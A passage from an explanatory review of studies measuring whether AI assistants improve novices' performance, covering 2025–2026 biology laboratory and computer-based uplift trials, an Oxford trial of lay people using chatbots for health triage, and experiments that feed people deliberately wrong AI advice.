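| Writing an article | Knowledge of marketing | Technology specialists gained only speed | Gain in quality not reported |
| Running a business | Later sales, with many other influences | Loss | Possible gain |

Quick feedback seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the reverse engineers could not run the program and the novices' average rate still rose sharply. Their task included many standard algorithms that the assistant recognised more reliably than people did. When an assistant is better than the novice, following it can improve the novice's results even if the novice can't check the answer. In the consulting case, by contrast, the assistant was worse than most of the people using it.

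Advice may be riskier when it has to suit particular circumstances. In Kenya, the right choice depended on the business, and in the consulting case it depended on details in the interviews, so a generally sensible answer could be wrong. At Alibaba, fixed rules limited what an agent could offer, which reduced both the damage a poor suggestion could do and the benefit of a good one.

There are too few studies to separate these explanations. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received slow feedback and also needed advice that fitted their business, and either could account for the losses. The trials also used different models, measured success differently and had different definitions of "less skilled". Newer models have since overtaken all the ones tested, so people may now gain on some of the tasks where they lost.

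The article experiment comes closest to a fair comparison of tasks, because the same people did both the writing and the planning with the same tools. But writing differs from planning in length and structure as well as in the knowledge it requires. A better test would keep the task the same and give half of the technology specialists a short guide to what makes a marketing article effective. If their edits then improved the AI's text, the main obstacle was that they hadn't known what to look for.

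## Two biology trials: finished work, partial progress and test scores

The article experiment compared planning with writing. Two biology studies from February 2026 allow a similar comparison, between practical laboratory work and answering hard biology questions on a computer. Both gave novices chat assistants from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the laboratory, the assistants made no clear difference to how many novices finished the work. On the computer, novices with assistants were more than three times as accurate as those without.

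### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people who could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, so even those who had studied some of the theory were novices at the practical work.

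Participants were randomly assigned to use either chat assistants and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using assistants. They worked alone towards set goals without instructions, so they had to find out which methods and materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

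There were five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Assistant and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
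| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with assistants and five without. None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059, in a one-sided test for a benefit). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with assistants succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of those without, and that difference was significant. This suggests a benefit in cell culture but does not establish one, because the comparison leaves out everyone who dropped out and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

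### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

Only nine people completed the core sequence, and counting completions doesn't distinguish, among the other 144, those who never began a task from those who failed at the very end. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The assistant group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step in molecular cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the figure as 16 of 17, probably because the three core tasks have 17 steps in total.

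The steps within a task build on one another, so a lead at 21 of 22 steps does not amount to 21 separate successes. Suppose 80 people with assistants and 64 without start a task, and half of those remaining in each group complete each later step. The groups shrink to 40 and 32, then 20 and 16, then 10 and 8. The assistant group leads at all four steps, although the assistant only helped people start.

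A lead in one task could also carry over to the next, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production. In the assistant group, 14 of the 53 people who passed cell culture (26%) succeeded at virus production, compared with 9 of 42 (21%) in the internet group. At the internet group's rate, the assistant group would have had about 11 successes, so about half of its lead in virus production could reflect more people having passed cell culture.

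The researchers' analysis of how far each person progressed is more informative than the count of steps. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that having an assistant helped people get further. This is fairly good evidence of a benefit but leaves room for doubt about any single task.

### Sooner, but no more often correct

The assistant group finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, in 33 days rather than 39. These averages cover a 53-day period and count people who were still trying at the end as having taken all 53 days. They therefore include people who failed, but they combine the effect of finishing faster with the effect of more people finishing. If 14 more people in every 100 finish, with an average of 22 days to spare, the group's average falls by about three days even if nobody else speeds up.

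Half of the assistant group had finished cell culture by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. The assistant group needed a median of three attempts to succeed, compared with four for the internet group. But the researchers found no clear time saving on the core sequence as a whole.

In molecular cloning, participants had to request materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with assistants made their first request sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. The assistants often gave wrong answers about which materials to use. They seem to have sped participants up without improving their choices. Participants could try as often as they liked, so starting sooner could have left more time to correct mistakes, but the assistant group's lead had disappeared by the final step.

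The trial therefore shows faster progress but no increase in completion of the whole sequence. It did not measure how often participants over-relied on assistants. Their wrong requests for materials can't be used to measure this, because the errors could have come from an assistant, a website, the participant's own guess or even from ignoring good advice.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

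So few people finished that one or two could have changed the main result. If one more person with an assistant had finished and one fewer without, the assistant group would have had the higher completion rate, 6.5% to 5.3%.

The researchers had expected many more people to finish, planning for completion rates of 18.8% without assistants and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. This chance, called statistical power, fell sharply because hardly anyone finished.

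Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Odds are the number of successes for each failure. In the internet group, 5 people finished and 71 did not, so the odds were 5/71, or about 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double to 0.14, which corresponds to a completion rate of

0.14 / (1 + 0.14) ≈ 12%.

If assistants raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would miss the effect nearly two times out of three. It would have a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3). By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 12%.

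The trial still rules out a very large effect. Since 4 of 77 people with assistants finished, the 95% confidence interval for their completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without assistants and 27% with them, which is far above the interval. The virologists surveyed expected 30% and 40%, so people who knew the work well were especially likely to overestimate how many novices could do it.

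Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, people with assistants would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with an assistant, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%. Under the model, the probability that assistants help at all is 85.5%.

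For the core sequence, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses evidence from the other tasks, in most of which the assistant group did better. This is reasonable if assistants help about equally across tasks, but less so if molecular cloning is a real exception. The researchers added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

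### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The computer study comes from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and exercises from eight sets, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants worked either with several chat assistants and the internet or with the internet alone. After statistical adjustment, their accuracy was about 5% without assistants and over 17% with them.

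The study's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the figure in those terms. But 17% is only 3.4 times 5%. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and Zhang and colleagues label its confidence interval as one when they report the full result. The calculation confirms it. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and

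0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%,

which agrees with "over 17%". If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached about 21%.

The two measures differ little here because accuracy was low. The gap grows quickly when people start with higher accuracy, as the table shows for the same odds ratio of 4.16.

| Accuracy without assistant | Accuracy with assistant | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
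| 5% | 18% | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 |

The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. From a baseline of 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27%, or about 2.4 to 5.3 times the baseline. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 is also a ratio of success rates, so the two can be compared. Its interval, 0.74 to 2.62, barely overlaps with the computer study's. The assistants therefore probably helped more in the computer study, though the published figures make the difference look larger than it was.

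### How solid the computer result is

Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight sets. Together they made almost 400 attempts, which show fairly precisely how those ten people performed but are a much weaker guide to how others would do. The other 47 participants had a scientific background and could program. They did the longer exercises, and most completed only one.

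The researchers assigned the 47 at random, but not the ten, who alternated between having assistants and not having them. Alternating removes differences in ability, because it compares people with themselves. But participants could remember what an assistant had taught them when they later worked without one, which would make the benefit look smaller. They also earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers. If they gave up more easily without an assistant, the benefit would look larger.

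Neither problem is likely to explain the whole result. On one set of virology questions, the average score was 5.1% without assistants and 27.7% with them. On a set about human pathogens, the averages were 10.4% and 41.3%.

On both sets, novices with assistants scored higher than experts without AI, who averaged 22.2% and 31.0%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison shows that novices with an assistant and more time can produce better answers than experts, but it doesn't show that they understand the subject as experts do.

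### When the models did better alone

The researchers also gave questions directly to the models.

| Question set | Novices with assistants | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

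On the first two sets, novices missed much of the help available to them, as also happened in a trial of health advice. On the last set, they seem to have added something of their own. But that result comes from only 18 questions, each answered by one person. The researchers also stopped collecting answers to this set early because a few participants had found questions from it online.

Novices can score below a model if they ask the wrong question, choose a weaker model or reject a right answer. Zhang and colleagues think under-reliance played a part, because participants who deferred more to the assistants tended to do better. By the researchers' count, 83.1% of participants tried at some point to verify what an assistant had told them, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which assistant to believe. These percentages fit a total of 77 rather than 57, so the count probably includes some people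 more than once. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini contradicted each other and searched elsewhere to settle the matter.

Checking the assistants' answers was sensible because they were often wrong on these questions, but it can also lead novices to reject right answers. Deferring to the assistants more would have raised scores on some of these question sets, though many answers would still have been wrong.

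Both groups were also overconfident. When participants said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% with assistants and 35% without. The assistant group's confidence therefore matched its results more closely. But this group also reported very high confidence more often, so it could still have made more confident mistakes. Suppose people with assistants are certain of 50 answers out of 100, and people without them are certain of 20. At those scores, the first group would be certain and wrong about 27 times, and the second 13 times.

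### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Each right answer on a test adds to the score, whereas failing one task in the laboratory meant missing the main outcome. If the computer study had counted only people who got three questions in a row right, an accuracy of 18% would have meant a success rate of about 0.6%. Almost nobody in either group would have succeeded, so the benefit would have been very hard to detect.

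The length of a task can also make a steady benefit hard to detect. If a job has ten steps and novices have a 75% chance of completing each one, about 6% of them would finish. If an assistant raised the chance to 80% at every step, about 11% would finish. That is nearly twice as many, an odds ratio of about 2, but the laboratory trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

But time alone doesn't explain the pattern. The longest exercise in the computer study, a virology design problem of up to 13 hours, was the only one on which assistants did not help. Scores were 53.4% with them and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, so the assistants had less to find. On a coding exercise of up to five hours, the average score was 16.7% without assistants and 77.8% with them, the largest gain in the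 study.

Hands-on skill is the most obvious difference between the studies. Text can explain a movement without enabling someone to perform it, and both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the results for individual tasks suggest that manual skill was not the main obstacle. Assistants showed the clearest benefit in cell culture, which requires careful technique and judging cells by eye. In molecular cloning, the assistant group finished slightly less often, even though much of the difficulty lay in working out which materials to use, a question an assistant could in principle have answered.

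Another possible explanation is that novices did not use the assistants as well as they could have. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. About 40% of the participants with assistants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped an assistant identify what had gone wrong. The scores of models working alone in the computer study support this explanation more directly.

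But using the assistants more did not clearly help. Total use in the laboratory ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture. Extra use may still have helped, because the estimates are imprecise and people who are stuck have more reason to ask. But the result suggests that telling novices to use an assistant more often would not be enough. Scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning predicted success much better.

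The remaining explanation is that the assistants gave wrong advice and novices failed to recognise it. This fits the results in molecular cloning, and later research supports the claim about wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the trial's chat transcripts and found that the assistants had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

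Frequent wrong advice does not by itself show that participants often over-relied on the assistants. A participant might have noticed that an answer was wrong but had no better one, or might have lost days checking it. Participants came to see the assistants as less useful over the eight weeks, which suggests that some did notice problems. Experts using the same assistants might have rejected the bad advice sooner, but the trial had no experts to compare with the novices.

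These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different implications for how much better models would help. More accurate advice should help people choose the right materials, even if they are no better at spotting errors. It would help less when someone knows what to do but doesn't yet have the manual skill. If the main problem is that people ask poor questions, the benefit will depend largely on whether newer assistants ask for missing information.

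### What newer models might change

METR notes that developers released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August 2025, but had little time left to use them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the laboratory tasks than those from mid-2025. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit today, at least where wrong advice held participants back.

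Nobody seems to have repeated the laboratory trial with the 2026 models yet. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of people with assistants would complete the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Their forecasts for the first trial were far too high, so they may now be overcorrecting. But if they are right about 2026, another trial of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference again. To learn more, researchers would need more participants or a task that more novices can finish, along with a record of which advice was wrong and who acted on it.

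## The health advice trial: where help is lost between model and user

On some question sets in the computer study of biology, models alone did much better than the novices who used them, and a trial of health advice found a far wider gap. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what might be wrong with a patient and what kind of care the patient needed. Language models given the full case description named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who looked for answers in their own way.

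Many people now use an assistant for this kind of decision. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Ten patients on paper

Three doctors wrote ten short cases about everyday health problems, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each case until they all agreed on which of five options was best: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

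In one case, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Every case included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what to mention.

The trial ran from August to October 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each person worked on up to two cases, and the researchers stopped when each of the four groups had given 600 answers.

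Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not count against them.

### Worse at naming the condition, no better at choosing care

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
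| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with an assistant | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had assistants (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the people with assistants named one, about 47% of the control group did, so the uplift on this measure was about −14 percentage points. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious conditions, which the doctors had marked as "red flags".

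No assistant significantly changed how often people chose the right course of action. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers were right, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on each comparison is about six points, so the trial could have missed only a small benefit.

People in the trial were worse at naming conditions when they used assistants, but the trial did not find that assistants led them to choose worse care. Bean and colleagues go further than these results in their online summary, where they write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment".

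The models were also much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. They chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, so someone who always followed them would have scored only about 13 points above the participants' 43.0%. With Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it could have been due to chance, while GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points below the model. The overall gap was much larger for naming conditions, where the models alone scored 94.9% and participants scored 34.5%.

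### Before the advice and after it

The transcripts show roughly where the right answers were lost. The researchers used GPT-4o to list every condition that the assistants had mentioned in each conversation, then compared these with the doctors' lists. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 67.0% for Llama 3 and 73.2% for Command R+, an average of about 69 in every 100 cases.

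| Stage | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when it sees the whole case | 95 |
| Assistant mentions a relevant condition to the user | 69 |
| User names a relevant condition in the final answer | At most 34 |

About 26 cases went wrong before the assistant had given the right suggestion, and at least 34 went wrong afterwards. At least half of the users whose assistant had suggested a relevant condition left it out of their answer.

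Both losses are somewhat more complicated than they look. The researchers directly asked the models for all relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask only what to do, which an assistant can answer without naming any condition. A model that lists five conditions also has five chances of a match, while users named 1.33 on average. Even a brief mention counted, so some users may have passed over a condition that the assistant had described as unlikely.

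Users were also poor at choosing among the suggestions they received. The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users' own judgement improved on picking suggestions at random by less than five percentage points.

### What people typed

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the assistant asked, but the other nine never did. One user with the gallstones case, for example, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about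 a third to 70%.

Small omissions could change the model's advice substantially. Two people with the headache case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care for the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but the missing word was medically important. Sudden onset and a stiff neck are both signs of a very serious problem, as the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out. The user mentioned the stiff neck but not the sudden onset, and GPT-4o neither acted on the stiff neck nor asked how the headache had begun. A doctor would not normally rely on the patient to know that the onset matters.

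The assistants also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the assistant began with a correct answer but added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One assistant advised a user in the UK to call a partial US phone number and also the Australian emergency number.

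People used the assistants in very different ways. Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the assistant little room to suggest anything else. One person trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have held back some symptoms on purpose and used them later to test the assistant's suggestions. In a case of kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

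### Several failures with one result

Over-reliance explains only some of these errors. The user who was ready to lie down in a dark room would have been over-relying on the assistant, because its advice was wrong. General scepticism would have helped this user only by leading them to seek help elsewhere, since they did not know which fact was missing. Someone who saw the right condition on the screen but left it out was under-relying on the assistant, and a warning to distrust it could have made that worse.

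The trial's main scores combine these failures. A wrong final answer could mean that the user left out a symptom, that the assistant misjudged a full description, or that the user picked a wrong suggestion from a list that also included the right one. The counts separate failures that occurred before the assistant made the right suggestion from those that occurred after. They don't show why users dropped a suggestion, because the participants did not think aloud.

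The results also fit the earlier explanation of why novices find answers hard to check. To choose between migraine and bleeding on the brain, a user has to know which symptom distinguishes them, and they lacked that same knowledge when deciding what to type.

### Whether cheaper tests would have found the problem

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test health assistants with exam questions or with a second language model that plays the patient. Bean and colleagues tried both to see whether either would have predicted the results of their trial.

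For the exam test, the researchers took 236 multiple-choice questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set based on medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score for a condition with the score of the people who had used that model on the matching case. The exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. The researchers describe the two scores as largely uncorrelated, so the exam would not have shown which cases people would find hard.

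In the simulation, GPT-4o played the patient. It received the full case and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three models ten times per case, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients, played by a language model with the full case in front of it, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%. Both figures were clearly better than those for real people, but the first was far below the models' 94.9%, so about a third of the right answers were lost when a language model had to obtain them through a chat. Some of the loss in the trial may therefore come from the chat format itself, though real people lost at least another 26 percentage points.

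The researchers then checked whether real people did better on the cases where simulated patients did better. For each model, they fitted a line through the ten cases. A slope of 0.33 means when the simulated score is 10 points higher, the human score is 3.3 points higher on average.

| Model | Slope for choosing care | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
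| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

These are slopes, not correlations, so they depend on how widely the simulated scores are spread. When choosing care, the simulated patients were always right or always wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model. Suppose they scored 0% on some cases and 100% on the rest, while real people scored 30% and 60% on the same two groups. The slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulated scores had separated the harder cases from the easier ones perfectly.

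The correlations can be estimated from the slopes and their margins, assuming the margins are 95% intervals. For choosing care, they are roughly 0.7 for GPT-4o, 0.6 for Llama 3 and 0.4 for Command R+, where 1 is a perfect match. For naming conditions, they are −0.4 for Llama 3 and about zero for the other two models. These estimates are very uncertain because there are only ten cases per model, but they suggest that the simulation partly indicated where people would choose the wrong care and did not indicate where they would fail to name the condition.

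Later research supports this. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users are easier for chatbots to deal with than real users. The simulated users were more easily satisfied and gave much more positive feedback, so testing with them may make a chatbot look better than it is. A simulator trained on real users' messages came closer to real behaviour.

Simulations can still help catch faults early. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots for Kenya, South Africa and India using simulated patients based on real conversations from each country. It reports that this reduces the number of failures that reach real users but does not eliminate them, partly because real conversations are longer and more varied. It recommends continued monitoring after launch.

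### Objections to the trial

Participants read about invented patients with symptoms such as a headache instead of having the symptoms themselves. A person in sudden, terrible pain might well mention the suddenness without being asked. Fear could also confuse their account, or make them call an ambulance whatever the assistant advised. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and suggest more realistic tests once assistants succeed on written ones. The cases also covered common conditions that many people would recognise, so the results might differ for rare ones.

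The written cases made the task easier in one respect, because every symptom was already in words and a participant could have copied out the whole description. Real patients have to notice their symptoms and describe them before an assistant can help. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this distance between a patient's experience and an orderly case the "preformulation gap", and argues that most tests of medical models start after someone has closed it. Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new patients.

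Participants also had little at stake. They were paid £2.25 each, and some may have typed a quick question and accepted the first reply. This could explain part of the gap between people and models, since boredom doesn't affect a model's answers. It explains less well the gap between people with assistants and the control group, who received the same pay and still named more relevant conditions. Low effort could account for that gap only if it reduced performance more in a chat than in a web search. That is possible, because an NHS page lists the warning signs even if the reader doesn't ask about them.

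The comparison also differed from the biology trials, where both groups could search the internet. Here, people in the assistant groups had to use the assistant at least once and reported relying on search much less than the control group did. The trial therefore shows what happened when people used an assistant in place of their usual sources. Someone who used an assistant and then checked the NHS website might have done better than either group.

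The most important objection today is that the models are old. The medical blog gutsandgrowth (2026) raises it in a post about the New York Times's report on the trial. According to the Times, OpenAI said that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

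Follow-up questions mainly address the help lost before the assistant gives advice. If they eliminated that loss, the assistant would mention a relevant condition in 95 cases out of 100. If users still kept it only half the time, about 48 in 100 would name a relevant condition, roughly what the control group managed without an assistant. To do clearly better, assistants would also have to help users recognise the right suggestion, perhaps by naming fewer conditions and explaining which symptoms point to each. Better follow-up questions might help with this too, because more information would let the assistant rule out more conditions.

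### Whether newer assistants have narrowed the gap

The best evidence on follow-up questions comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 13,917 people who described their own symptoms in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of an assistant running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chat assistants do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, in some cases by asking a doctor's standard questions and in others by asking questions the model chose.

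All four were more accurate than the user-guided version, by about 28% on average. Standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who read the same conversations and made their own lists were less accurate than the assistant, but they could not ask the patient further questions.

These were real patients, which answers one objection to the Oxford trial. But a list counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among its first five entries. The researchers could also check only the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and they relied on those people's own accounts of it. Most importantly, they scored the assistant's list and did not measure what users believed or did after reading it, even though a user whose list includes the right diagnosis still has to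 pick it out.

Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or mistaken information from lay people. Judging by the Oxford transcripts, this seems to explain at most half of the drop, since at least 34 of the about 60 lost cases went wrong after the assistant had mentioned a relevant condition. Google's results are good evidence that an interview can recover many of the others.

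People also seem willing to answer an assistant's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay people valued an assistant that asked about their situation first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants that guided them through preparing for a medical appointment. Users of the structured assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Doctors rated the structured conversations as more thorough and about equally safe. The study had no group without AI, and feeling prepared does not guarantee a better decision.

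A smaller study tested an assistant in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching the chats never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Because a doctor watched every chat, it also shows little about people who use an assistant alone at home.

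Tests of newer models, run without users, have given conflicting results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health assistant that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians. The assistant recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies. *CARE-Bench* reports that the assistant also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

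Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that this test worked like an exam. The assistant had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions, which is not how people use it. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and blame the format for the failures. They may be right about the models, but neither test included lay users, and the Oxford trial gives good reason not to infer how well people do with a model from the model's own score, high or low.

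No published trial seems to have repeated the full Oxford comparison with a 2026 assistant, measuring people's decisions with and without it as well as the assistant's own answers. A September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that experiments on whether people follow chatbots' health advice mostly measured what people said they would do. The part of the gap caused by missing information has probably narrowed for assistants that interview users properly, but it is unknown whether users have become better at picking out the right answer.

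*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared yet. According to the description on Syfrah, participants first gave their own diagnosis and choice of care for a written case, then consulted either the chat assistant DeepSeek or a search engine and could change their answers. The first answers let the researchers count how many people dropped a right answer after using the assistant and how many corrected a wrong one, which the Oxford design could not show.

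## Experiments that give people wrong advice

In the health advice trial, a wrong final answer could have several causes, only some of which were over-reliance. Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by making the assistant give advice they know is wrong, so anyone who follows it is over-relying by definition.

### What planted errors buy and cost

Researchers plant wrong answers because an assistant's real errors can be too rare to study easily. If an assistant is wrong 2% of the time, researchers have to watch 5,000 decisions to see how people respond to 100 wrong answers. If they make it wrong half the time, they need only 200. They can also give some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question. This helps separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the question, which is hard to do in ordinary use because assistants tend to fail on hard questions that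 people would also find hard alone.

The main drawback of these experiments is that their error rate is unlike that of real use. An experiment in which the assistant is always wrong can measure how often people follow bad advice, but not whether the assistant helps them overall, because nobody gets good advice to gain from. It can't detect under-reliance either, since rejecting all the advice is the best policy. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones assistants make on their own.

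### Giving up "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (July 2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro report five online experiments in which they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, an assistant that was almost always wrong about these details. In the first experiment people queried it live, and in the others they saw wrong answers it had given earlier.

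The largest effect came in the second experiment, with 310 people. Those without the assistant said "I don't know", or gave no real answer, on 44% of questions, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In the other four experiments, when answers carried no payment, the share of such responses was 17–36% without the assistant and 1–6% with it.

People with the assistant answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the experiments, again without payment, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, the assistant replaced a right answer that someone would otherwise have given.

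In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The average rose from 29.6 without the assistant to 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. The study's abstract says confidence nearly doubled, but that fits only the people paid for accuracy, whose average rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

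| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know" without assistant | "I don't know" with assistant | Right without assistant | Right with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
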